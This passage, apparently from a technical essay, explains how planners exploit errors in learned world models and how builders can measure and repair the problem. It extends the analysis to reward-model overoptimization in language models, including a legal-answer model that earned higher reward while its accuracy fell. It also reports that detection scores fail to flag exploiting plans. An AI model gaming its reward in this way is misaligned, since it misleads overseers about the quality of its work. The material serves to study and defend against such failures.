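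Like a Dreamer agent, this agent learned a policy beforehand instead of searching for a plan at each step, so the selection for exploiting the model's errors happened during training.

### Why prediction accuracy is a poor test

Developers usually check a world model by measuring its prediction error on data held back from training. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this error predicts how well an agent using the model will perform. The paper compared 1,000 models of cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. When error was measured on data from expert runs, agents with more accurate models tended to earn more reward. When it was measured on data covering the whole range of possible states, the paper found no clear relationship between accuracy and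 reward.

Lambert and colleagues also altered the last layer of a good cartpole model, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner perform worse without making the predictions worse. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy on held-back data rose slightly. This shows that an accurate model can be bad for planning, but because they built the model on purpose, it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later review, calls the relationship between model accuracy and planning performance "highly nuanced" and cites evidence that extra accuracy brings diminishing gains.

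The type of search matters too. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes planning as "an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In one of its examples, a planner controlled a simulated chemical reactor through three valves and had to raise the reactor's output from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. Gradient planning produced abrupt valve movements, and the reactor departed from the model's prediction and exceeded its pressure limit of 300 kilopascals.

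On cartpole, Boney and colleagues found that the planner did not exploit the model's errors, because the model was already good and the planner stayed close to the model's training data. On half-cheetah, which has more joints to control, gradient planning failed completely, while the cross-entropy method still worked but exploited the model to some extent. They got gradient planning to work by penalizing unfamiliar plans. A builder who switches to gradient planning to save computation may therefore need a better model or a safeguard such as this penalty.

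### Plans that get worse as the search goes on

The most systematic measurements come from Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example*. An adversarial example is an input optimised until a network misjudges it. They made one from coloured blocks, and an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. Planning with a latent world model is similar, but it optimises actions instead of pixels. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed.

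The experiments used world models that other researchers had already released. The main tests used DINO-WM, which plans in the features of a frozen image encoder, on the Wall task, and LeWorldModel on the Cube and TwoRoom tasks. In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. In Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube. There were 148 problems for Wall and 200 for each of the other two tasks.

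Tian and colleagues planned with the cross-entropy method, using LeWorldModel's block-pushing settings of 300 candidates per round and 30 rounds. Such a planner normally executes only its final plan, but they executed the plan from every round in a simulator, always from the same starting state. They compared each plan's predicted cost with the cost computed from the frame the simulator reached.

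On Wall, the share of problems solved rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds and then fell to 0.39 after 30. With 60 rounds it was 0.28. The predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse. The share solved fell less on the other tasks, from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom.

They also executed 50 candidates from a single round of the search to compare their predicted and real costs. At round 10 on Wall, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs, compared with 44% at round 20. This fits the formula above. As the candidates become more alike, the real differences between them probably shrink, so the model's errors account for more of the ranking.

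### How common the problem is

Tian and colleagues measure a planner by its adversarial rate. This is the fraction of problems that the final plan fails, out of those that the plan from at least one round solves. They applied the measure to thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which averages all the candidates and gives better-scoring ones more weight, instead of keeping only the best. In the table, CEM stands for the cross-entropy method.

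| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Problems the final plan lost, out of those solved in some round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | LeWorldModel | CEM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | CEM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
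| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT | LeWorldModel | CEM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | CEM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

They conclude that the planners in the first seven rows need repair and that the other six are sound. The dividing line falls in a gap in the results, between 8% and 14%, and isn't based on how much failure a particular use could tolerate. LeWorldModel appears on both sides of the line, so a good result on one task doesn't show that a model is sound for another.

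The adversarial rate also makes long searches look somewhat worse than they are. On Wall with CEM, 122 problems had a successful plan in some round, but even the best single round solved only about 83, so on many problems the plan must have switched between succeeding and failing during the search. Stopping every search at round 11 would have solved about 25 more problems, not 64. Still, on all 61 Wall problems where a comparison was possible, the planner discarded a working plan for a failing one that the model gave a lower cost.

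### Why the predictions don't reveal a bad plan

A less demanding safeguard would be to score each final plan for signs of trouble and reject the suspicious ones. Tian and colleagues tried several scores on problems the planner had solved in an earlier round. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failed plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

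The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing, at 0.47 and 0.46. Among several other novelty scores, the best reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. Among scores based on the actions themselves, the best reached 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube.

These scores fail because the planner has already optimised what they measure. It chose the plan because the predicted ending resembled the goal, and real pictures of the goal look ordinary. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real frame would be. A person looking at decoded pictures of the predicted endings would probably also struggle to spot these plans.

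Restricting the planner to the range of actions seen in training raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52, but lowered it on Cube from 0.64 to 0.61 and on TwoRoom from 0.77 to 0.70. Only 3% of the actions on Cube had been outside that range. Most of the bad plans there combined actions within the range into sequences whose outcomes the model mispredicted.

### Reading the actions back from the prediction

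A plan is easier to check than an adversarial image because the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted states are known. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the action between two consecutive latent states. Suppose the plan tells the kitchen robot's gripper to move 6 centimetres, but the network estimates a movement of 3 centimetres from the predicted states. The planner can then penalize the plan for the mismatch. Tian and colleagues call this the round-trip check.

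In these world models, one predicted step covers a block of five actions. Moving right by 1, 2, 0, 2 and 1 centimetres ends in the same place as moving right by 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so no network could recover the individual actions from the two states alone. The check therefore reads back only their sum. For a plan $a$ with $H$ blocks, the mismatch is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \rVert^2,$$

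where $g$ is the small network and $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in block $t$. The planner then minimises

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a),$$

where $\hat c$ is the original predicted cost and $\lambda$ is a weight that the planner rescales in every round. Suppose a good plan has a predicted cost of 1.0 and a mismatch of 0.1, and a bad plan has a predicted cost of 0.6 and a mismatch of 0.9. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are 1.1 and 1.5, so the planner now prefers the good plan. The check doesn't have to recognise every bad plan. It only has to penalise the bad ones enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference.

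| World model, task and planner | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube, CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube, MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher, CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The network trained in minutes, and Tian and colleagues report that the check added at most 3.1% to planning time. Stopping the search early recovered less. Even the best single round reached only 0.56 on Wall and 0.68 on Cube. The gain on Reacher, a jointed-arm task, was small, probably because its actions are torques whose effects don't simply add up.

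The check doesn't help every planner. It brought no significant gain for planners with a low adversarial rate, and success on PushT with JEPA-WM fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Searching longer can still lower success even with the check in place. On Wall, going from 30 to 60 rounds lowered it from 0.76 to 0.65.

A kitchen robot could also make mistakes that this check would miss. If the world model wrongly predicts that a tall stack of plates will stay upright, the predicted gripper movement may still match the planned actions exactly. The mismatch would then be small, and the robot could drop the plates.

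### Mislabelled data behind the worst results

The high failure rate on Wall came from an unexpected mismatch in the released training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored position labels. DINO-WM learned both, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

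Tian and colleagues corrected the labels using the simulator and trained the model further on them. The success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. The same extra training on the original labels gave a success rate of only 0.42 on a set of 50 problems, so the improvement came from correcting the labels.

This weakens the Wall result as evidence about world models in general. The two highest rates in the table come from a model trained on faulty data, and most of the damage disappeared with correct data. The failures on Cube and Reacher came from a different model trained on different data, so this error doesn't explain them. But on Cube the success rate fell by only four percentage points from its peak.

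The Wall result is still a useful warning for builders. The validation data contained the same error as the training data, so the model's validation loss looked normal. On TwoRoom, re-estimating some of LeWorldModel's normalisation statistics cut its validation loss, the usual measure of accuracy, from 0.066 to 0.012, but its adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

### How to run the test

A builder with a simulator can use the same measurement on a new planner.

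1. Choose about 50 problems that played no part in tuning the planner. Each needs a starting state that the simulator can restore exactly.
2. Run the search once on each problem, with the number of candidates and rounds that the finished agent will use. Save the plan after every round.
3. Execute every saved plan from the starting state without replanning. Record whether it reaches the goal, what it really costs and whether it causes any harm.
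4. Count the problems that at least one saved plan solved. Then count how many of those the final plan fails, and divide the second number by the first.
5. Plot the predicted and real costs against the number of rounds. If the predicted cost keeps falling while the real cost rises, the planner is exploiting the model.

The record of harm is not part of the published test, which would count a plan that clears the table but breaks the wine glass as a success. A builder can also use the record to count the problems on which the search found a harmless plan and then replaced it with a harmful one.

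The test must run without replanning, because replanning hides the failures. On Wall with replanning, the ordinary planner scored 0.88, almost the same as the 0.89 it scored with the check. The standard settings for that test stopped each search after 10 rounds, before the plans got worse, and gave the agent a second attempt. A second attempt lets an agent correct a mistake like stopping on the wrong side of a wall, but it can't undo damage such as a broken glass.

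The test is worth repeating with twice as many rounds, since someone with a faster computer may later search for longer. With 30 rounds and 50 problems, the basic test takes 1,500 executions. That is easy in a simulator, but with a physical robot someone would have to reset the table each time. Executing only the plans from rounds 5, 10, 20 and 30 would reduce the total to 200.

A Dreamer agent does not search at run time, so the builder can instead save the agent's policy at intervals during training. The builder can then run each version in the real environment and check whether the real score falls while the imagined score rises.

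### What the test cannot show

The test requires letting bad plans fail, which is too dangerous when the plans are for a robot beside a child or a chemical reactor near its pressure limit. A hand-built simulator helps, but only if it accurately models whatever the planner might exploit. If glasses can't break in the simulator, for example, the test will miss robot plans that would break them in reality.

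Checking a plan with a second learned model is a weak substitute for executing it. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) surveyed 55 management research papers and found that all but two used a learned model to estimate how much a new decision rule would help. They then built an artificial dataset on matching refugees to cities so that no rule could do better than random assignment. Standard methods still reported employment gains of around 60%.

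Training one model to choose decisions and another to judge them did not solve the problem. Bastani and colleagues explain that both models can have the same bias where data are scarce, and the chosen decisions exploit that bias. In the Wall experiments, a second model trained on the same faulty position labels would probably have rated the same oversized actions as good. Wang and colleagues likewise say that a model's value as an evaluator depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates.

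Bastani and colleagues prefer a method that uses only the recorded cases in which the old decision matched the new one. It works well when there are few possible decisions, but a robot's logs will almost never contain the exact 25 actions that its planner produced.

The adversarial rate also leaves out problems that no round solves, which were 26 of the 148 on Wall. The planner may have exploited the model on some of these from the start. Even if the final plans lose none of 50 problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. That rate may be acceptable for a robot that moves foam blocks, but not for one that carries hot coffee past people all day.

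### The same problem in language models

A language model that only samples tokens doesn't compare outcomes, so it has no predicted score to exploit. Its mistakes are ordinary prediction errors, and generating more text doesn't select for them. This changes when developers train the model or choose among its outputs using a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer.

In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. This has the same structure as the example with 1,000 plans. Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could score as many answers as they needed, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected answers that the small models scored highly, or trained the language model to produce such answers, and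 checked the results with the large model.

The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling the large model's score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and selecting from more samples after that makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar formula, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

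Gao and colleagues point out that simple random noise cannot explain the fall, because their formula for normally distributed errors predicts continued improvement. The small reward models must have made larger or more systematic mistakes on the answers that optimisation favoured. A penalty for moving away from the original model stopped the process earlier but didn't give a better result for the same distance moved.

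*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that true quality changes direction at most once as best-of-n selection gets stronger.

An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer exactly three points too high but still ranks the answers correctly. Likewise, a world model that underestimates the value of every plan by the same amount is inaccurate but harmless for planning.

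Training the reward model on more data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model instead of people to make the comparisons. Over the range they tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%. A formula with $\log M$ fitted some of their data about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They also concluded that optimising a reward behaves much like using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a normal distribution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on new feedback slows the decline, but helps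 less each time.

The decline can be hard to notice. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions earned higher rewards early in training while its accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, it wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points.

Best-of-n sampling draws all its candidates from a language model that has learned to write like people, so most of them are at least sensible. A planner lacks this safeguard. The cross-entropy method starts from random movements, and each round can move further from anything in the training data. Reinforcement learning on a language model can drift in a similar way, since each update starts from the previous one.

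As with tampering, an RL-trained language model learns to exploit its reward during training, while a planner can find a way to exploit its world model each time it plans, including in situations nobody tested. But a builder can fix the planner without retraining the world model, by changing the search or adding a check, as on Wall.

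## Keeping the planner within what its model knows

Builders can reduce model exploitation by keeping the search close to situations the model predicts well, or by improving the model where the search tends to go. Most of the methods were developed between 2018 and 2020 on simulated robots whose joint positions and speeds the model received directly. The latent planners of 2026 still use only some of these methods.

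### Several models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same job. If one of them wrongly predicts that a flick of the wrist will land the mug in the rack, the others may predict a spill, which keeps the plan's average score low.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, the planner that made ensembles popular. PETS trains five networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded data. Each network outputs a bell curve over the next state, which captures randomness in the world. Disagreement between the networks captures uncertainty from having too little data. To score a plan, PETS runs 20 simulated copies of the robot through the networks and averages their rewards.

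Averaging the estimates of several models weakens the selection effect. In the earlier example, the planner picked the one good plan over 1,000 worse ones only 12% of the time. If five models make independent errors, averaging their estimates cuts the standard deviation of the error from 2 to $2/\sqrt5$, or about 0.89, and the planner picks the good plan 88% of the time.

On half-cheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method without a world model. Chua and colleagues also compared simpler versions of PETS. A single network without bell curves generally did worst, and the full ensemble did best on every task except cartpole.

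The weak point is the assumption that the networks make independent errors. Five networks trained on Wall's faulty position labels would all make the same mistake. Chua and colleagues also warn that when inputs are unlike a network's training data, the width of its bell curve is arbitrary.

Many latent planners no longer predict a bell curve over possible next states. V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM predict a single next state (Khan and Šiljak, 2026, *Nothing to Disagree About*), so a builder who wants an uncertainty estimate has to add one. The usual way is to train several predictors on top of one frozen encoder, but then none of them can detect anything the encoder leaves out.

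### Short rollouts from real states

Since errors build up over a rollout, a builder can simply make rollouts shorter. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, did this for an agent that learns a policy from imagined experience, as Dreamer does. Their method, MBPO, picks a state that the robot really visited and runs the model for only $k$ steps from there. Their guarantee simplifies to

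$$\text{real return} \ge \text{estimated return} - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\gamma$ the discount rate. The term $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error under the new policy. Longer rollouts shrink the first term in the brackets and increase the second. At $\gamma = 0.99$, using the model improves the guarantee only if $\epsilon_m$ is smaller than $\epsilon_\pi$. If it is 10% smaller, the best length is about 11 steps, and if it is half as large, about 70.

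In practice, even shorter rollouts worked well. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate to learn from. On a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. Janner and colleagues found little sign of exploitation on Hopper, because predicted and real returns rose and fell together.

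Current latent planners keep their rollouts short. Each search starts from the latest camera frame, and the planners that Tian and colleagues tested look five predicted steps ahead. But a planner without a critic doesn't account for harm that happens after the rollout ends, such as a stack of plates toppling two seconds later.

### Charging for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, let the agent leave familiar territory but charge it for doing so. They replace the reward $r$ with

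$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the price. A planner that minimises cost would add $\lambda u$ instead. Their agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect new data to correct its model.

They prove that the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ earns a real return $\eta$ of at least

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \bigl[\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\bigr],$$

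where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total estimated error along the path that policy $\pi$ takes in the model. The agent therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that stays where the model is accurate. The proof assumes that $u$ is never smaller than the real error. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any network in its ensemble predicts, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this comes with no such guarantee.

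The penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 standard datasets, though results often varied widely between runs. The exception was a Hopper dataset that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, where the agent scored 24 with the penalty and 56 without it, on a scale where an expert scores 100. An agent that only imitated the recordings scored 112.

Yu and colleagues also tested tasks that differed from the recorded ones. In one, the agent had to use recordings of a half-cheetah running to learn to jump while running.

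| Task | Best recorded attempt | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah: jump | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Ant: run at a 30-degree angle | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 |

A related method, MOReL, sets a hard limit on uncertainty and ends any rollout that exceeds it in a heavily penalised state. MOPO's softer penalty lets an agent pass through states where the model is uncertain if the reward beyond them is large enough. That helps a robot find a new gait, but a hard limit seems more suitable for a robot working beside a child.

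The idea is still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to physical robots, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a general formula. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) writes the JEPA planning cost in the same form, as $C_{\text{goal}} + \beta\, C_{\text{unc}}$, the cost of missing the goal plus a weighted penalty for uncertainty.

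None of this corrects a bad objective, because the uncertainty charge is zero for any harm that the model predicts with complete confidence.

### Replanning and getting stuck

PETS replans after every action, and nearly every latent planner does something similar. Replanning can correct a flawed plan only if the new observation differs from the old one.

*Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) followed JEPA planners through tasks where an agent pushes a block to a target. In 12 of 15 settings, at least 96% of the failures were stalls, in which the block didn't move while the model usually kept predicting progress. The agent typically moved out and back. The gradient planner started each search from the remainder of the previous plan, so when the state hadn't changed, it returned nearly the same plan.

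A more random search didn't solve this. With the cross-entropy method, the plans changed and the agent kept moving, but in three settings that Lee and colleagues checked, the block still stayed in place in 90 to 99% of failures. This was mostly because the model scored staying put too high and useful pushes too low.

One of their remedies gives the planner a memory of its mistakes. After each executed action, the agent stores the difference between the latent state it reached and the one it predicted:

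$$r_t = z_{t+1} - \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t).$$

It then adds this difference to later predictions for similar states and actions. If the robot pushes a plate that doesn't move, the model predicts that the same push will fail again. The memory lasts for one episode and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The memory worked best after Lee and colleagues had also trained the model on the planner's own executions.

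### Training on the planner's own bad plans

If a planner keeps choosing plans that rely on the model's errors, the obvious response is to execute those plans, record what happens and train the model on the results. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested this on DINO-WM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. The gap arises because the model is trained to predict the next state in recorded data, but a planner then uses it to search for actions.

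They compared it with adversarial training, which needs no new executions. That method takes recorded steps and makes small changes $\delta$ to the latent state and the action, choosing the changes that most increase the model's error. It then trains the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a} \lVert \mathrm{pred}_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\, a_t+\delta_a) - z_{t+1}\rVert^2\Bigr].$$

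The table gives success rates over 50 attempts with replanning. The first three columns of results use gradient planning.

| Task | Original model | Trained on the planner's plans | Adversarial training | Original model, cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

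Training the model on the planner's plans made no difference on two of the three tasks where Agrawal and colleagues tried it. They attribute this to the predicted cost, which stayed about as bumpy as before, with many local minima where a gradient planner can get stuck. Adversarial training smoothed it out. Lee and colleagues likewise found that training on the planner's own executions wasn't enough by itself, because the agent still sometimes failed, mostly by staying idle.

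Smoothing changes the action but keeps the recorded outcome $z_{t+1}$ as the target, so the model learns that small changes to an action make no difference. This assumption can be unsafe. It is nearly true when placing a glass in the middle of a table, but at the edge, moving the glass one centimetre further can make it fall. Changes that are too large also hurt performance, and the builder has to find the right size by trial and error.

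Agrawal and colleagues report almost no gap between predicted and real cost when planning with the cross-entropy method. They measured this in PointMaze. Tian and colleagues found exploitation in Wall but not in PointMaze, so the result is weak evidence that sampling planners are safe in general.

### CriticJEPA: let the model choose, but not search

Planners use a world model both to compare plans and to improve them. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) shows that a model can compare plans well but give poor guidance on how to change them.

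They write the predicted cost of a plan as its true cost minus the model's optimism $\epsilon$, the amount by which the model underestimates the cost. The direction in which a gradient planner moves then splits into two parts:

$$-\nabla_a C_{\text{pred}}(a) = \underbrace{-\nabla_a C_{\text{true}}(a)}_{\text{improves the plan}} + \underbrace{\nabla_a\, \epsilon(a)}_{\text{increases the optimism}}.$$

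Early in a search the plan is poor, so the first part tends to be large. It shrinks to zero as the plan approaches a true optimum, and any further movement comes from the second part. An error can also be small but steep. If $\epsilon(a) = 0.01\sin(1000a)$, the model is never wrong by more than 0.01, yet the slope of its error reaches 10. Such an error rarely changes which of two quite different plans looks better, but it can completely misdirect a gradient planner.

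Liu and colleagues measured this on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. They used H-JEPA, a hierarchical planner whose upper levels set subgoals for the levels below. Across 720 situations, the first 10 gradient steps cut the real error (the distance from the subgoal in latent space) from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps, the real error was 23.4, and the model's optimism had roughly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

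They then tested how well the same model could rank plans from different sources. In each of 300 saved situations, they executed eight plans from each source and compared the model's ranking with the actual ranking. Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation | Model picks the best plan | Real error of the picked plan | Average optimism |
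|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model ranked recorded actions most accurately and optimised plans no better than chance. Part of the difference may be that all eight optimised plans had been selected by a search, so they may have been similar in quality and harder to tell apart. It is harder to explain their average optimism of 17.4 this way.

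The recorded actions gave the worst result even though the model ranked them well. Liu and colleagues had retrieved them from moments that looked like the present one, without considering the goal, so most of the plans didn't lead to it.

To fix this, they generate plausible plans that also aim at the goal. They take recorded stretches of movement and treat the state the robot reached as if it had been the goal. They then train a second network, the proposer, to produce the recorded actions from the starting state and that goal. When the robot has to act, the proposer generates up to a few hundred plans at each level, and the unchanged world model picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

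An optional step improves each proposal with a few gradient updates before the model chooses. It minimises

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\lVert a - a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2,$$

where $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the original proposal, $d$ is the number of values in the plan and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The second term works as an anchor by penalising movement away from the proposal.

| Task (levels) | Gradient search | One proposal, no comparison | Model chooses | Five anchored updates, then model chooses |
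|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (3) | 68% | 45% | 79% | 89% |
| Push-T (2) | 43% | 35% | 52% | 57% |
| Push-T (3) | 9% | 18% | 19% | 23% |
| Cube (2) | 49% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Cube (3) | 49% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FourRoom (3) | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On AntMaze, the version with five updates used 26 times less computation than gradient search. In a test with one of the AntMaze models, success peaked at 95% after two updates and fell to 91% after 20. The hierarchy also set fewer impossible subgoals. When the model simply chose among proposals, the share of subgoals inside walls fell from 2.3% to 0.3%.

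The evidence for the method is strongest on AntMaze and two-level Push-T, where using the world model to choose among proposals clearly improved on a single proposal. On Cube and FourRoom, the proposer had learned to imitate successful behaviour and solved every problem with a single proposal, so the world model added nothing. On two-level Cube, success was lower with the gradient updates, but that version also started from fewer proposals.

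### Can the uncertainty estimates be trusted?

Ensembles and uncertainty penalties help only if the uncertainty estimate rises when the model is wrong. Khan and Šiljak tested this on DINO-WM with a simulated pusher and a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors on the same frozen encoder and used their disagreement as the estimate. A separate network converted predicted latent states into positions, which let them measure the real error in pixels.

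Under normal conditions, disagreement predicted the error one step ahead fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Over the long rollouts that a planner relies on, the correlation fell almost to chance level. The researchers then changed the simulated world partway through.

| Change | Real error | Disagreement | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor becomes slippery | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
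| Friction between pusher and block rises | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Something shoves the block by 80 pixels | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell. An alarm went off in 5% of normal runs but only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction.

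Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to what the predictors had learned. The predictors used the pusher's velocity but not the block's response to earlier pushes, which was the only evidence that the floor had changed. Since none of the three used that evidence, the change gave their predictions no reason to diverge, and Khan and Šiljak expect a more varied ensemble to do no better. They trained their predictors on far less data than the original DINO-WM and tested only one task, but the original model also did not use the block's response.

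A further difficulty is that the novelty scores Tian and colleagues tried could not reliably identify failing plans when a search had produced them.

The last column of the table is more encouraging. It shows surprise, the difference between the predicted next state and the one the robot then observes, which rose with every change in the table. A builder can have the robot slow down or stop when surprise jumps, and conformal methods use the same signal to set safety margins. But surprise can be measured only after the robot acts, so it can stop the robot from carrying a second mug across a wet floor, though not the first.

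### What caution costs

Planning is attractive mainly because it should let an agent solve problems it has never practised. Each repair reduces that ability, because the planner cannot always distinguish an untried solution from a mistaken prediction.

Suppose the kitchen robot's usual way of loading the rack has a predicted cost of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.1. A new way, carrying two plates at once, has a predicted cost of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are 2.1 and 1.5, so the robot tries the new way. With $\lambda = 5$ they are 2.5 and 3.5, so it keeps to the usual way, whether or not the new one would have worked.

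Some repairs restrict the agent more than others. With MOPO's penalty, half-cheetah could still score more than twice as high at jumping as the best attempt in the recorded data. Methods that kept the agent close to the recorded behaviour reached at most 1,070 on that task, below the best recorded attempt. CriticJEPA is closer to these stricter methods, because it can choose only among plans like those in its data, apart from small corrections. Its "unseen" tasks used new pairs of start and goal, so they didn't test whether it could find a new kind of movement.

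A builder can recover some of the lost ability by letting the agent explore somewhere safe. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) uses disagreement among predictions to guide the agent towards uncertain outcomes, so that it learns from them. A kitchen robot could learn to carry two plates in a simulator, or practise with plastic cups, before working under a strict penalty in a real home. This works only for situations the builder thinks to include, and only if disagreement indicates what the model doesn't know.

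### The penalty that holds a language model near its original

Developers of language models commonly use a similar restraint during reinforcement learning. They maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $y$ is an answer and KL is the divergence used earlier to measure how far a model has moved. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives a strange answer once in a million times, and a flawed reward scores that answer 5 points above all the others, which score equally. After training, its probability rises to only about 0.015% with $\beta = 1$, but to 99.8% with $\beta = 0.25$.

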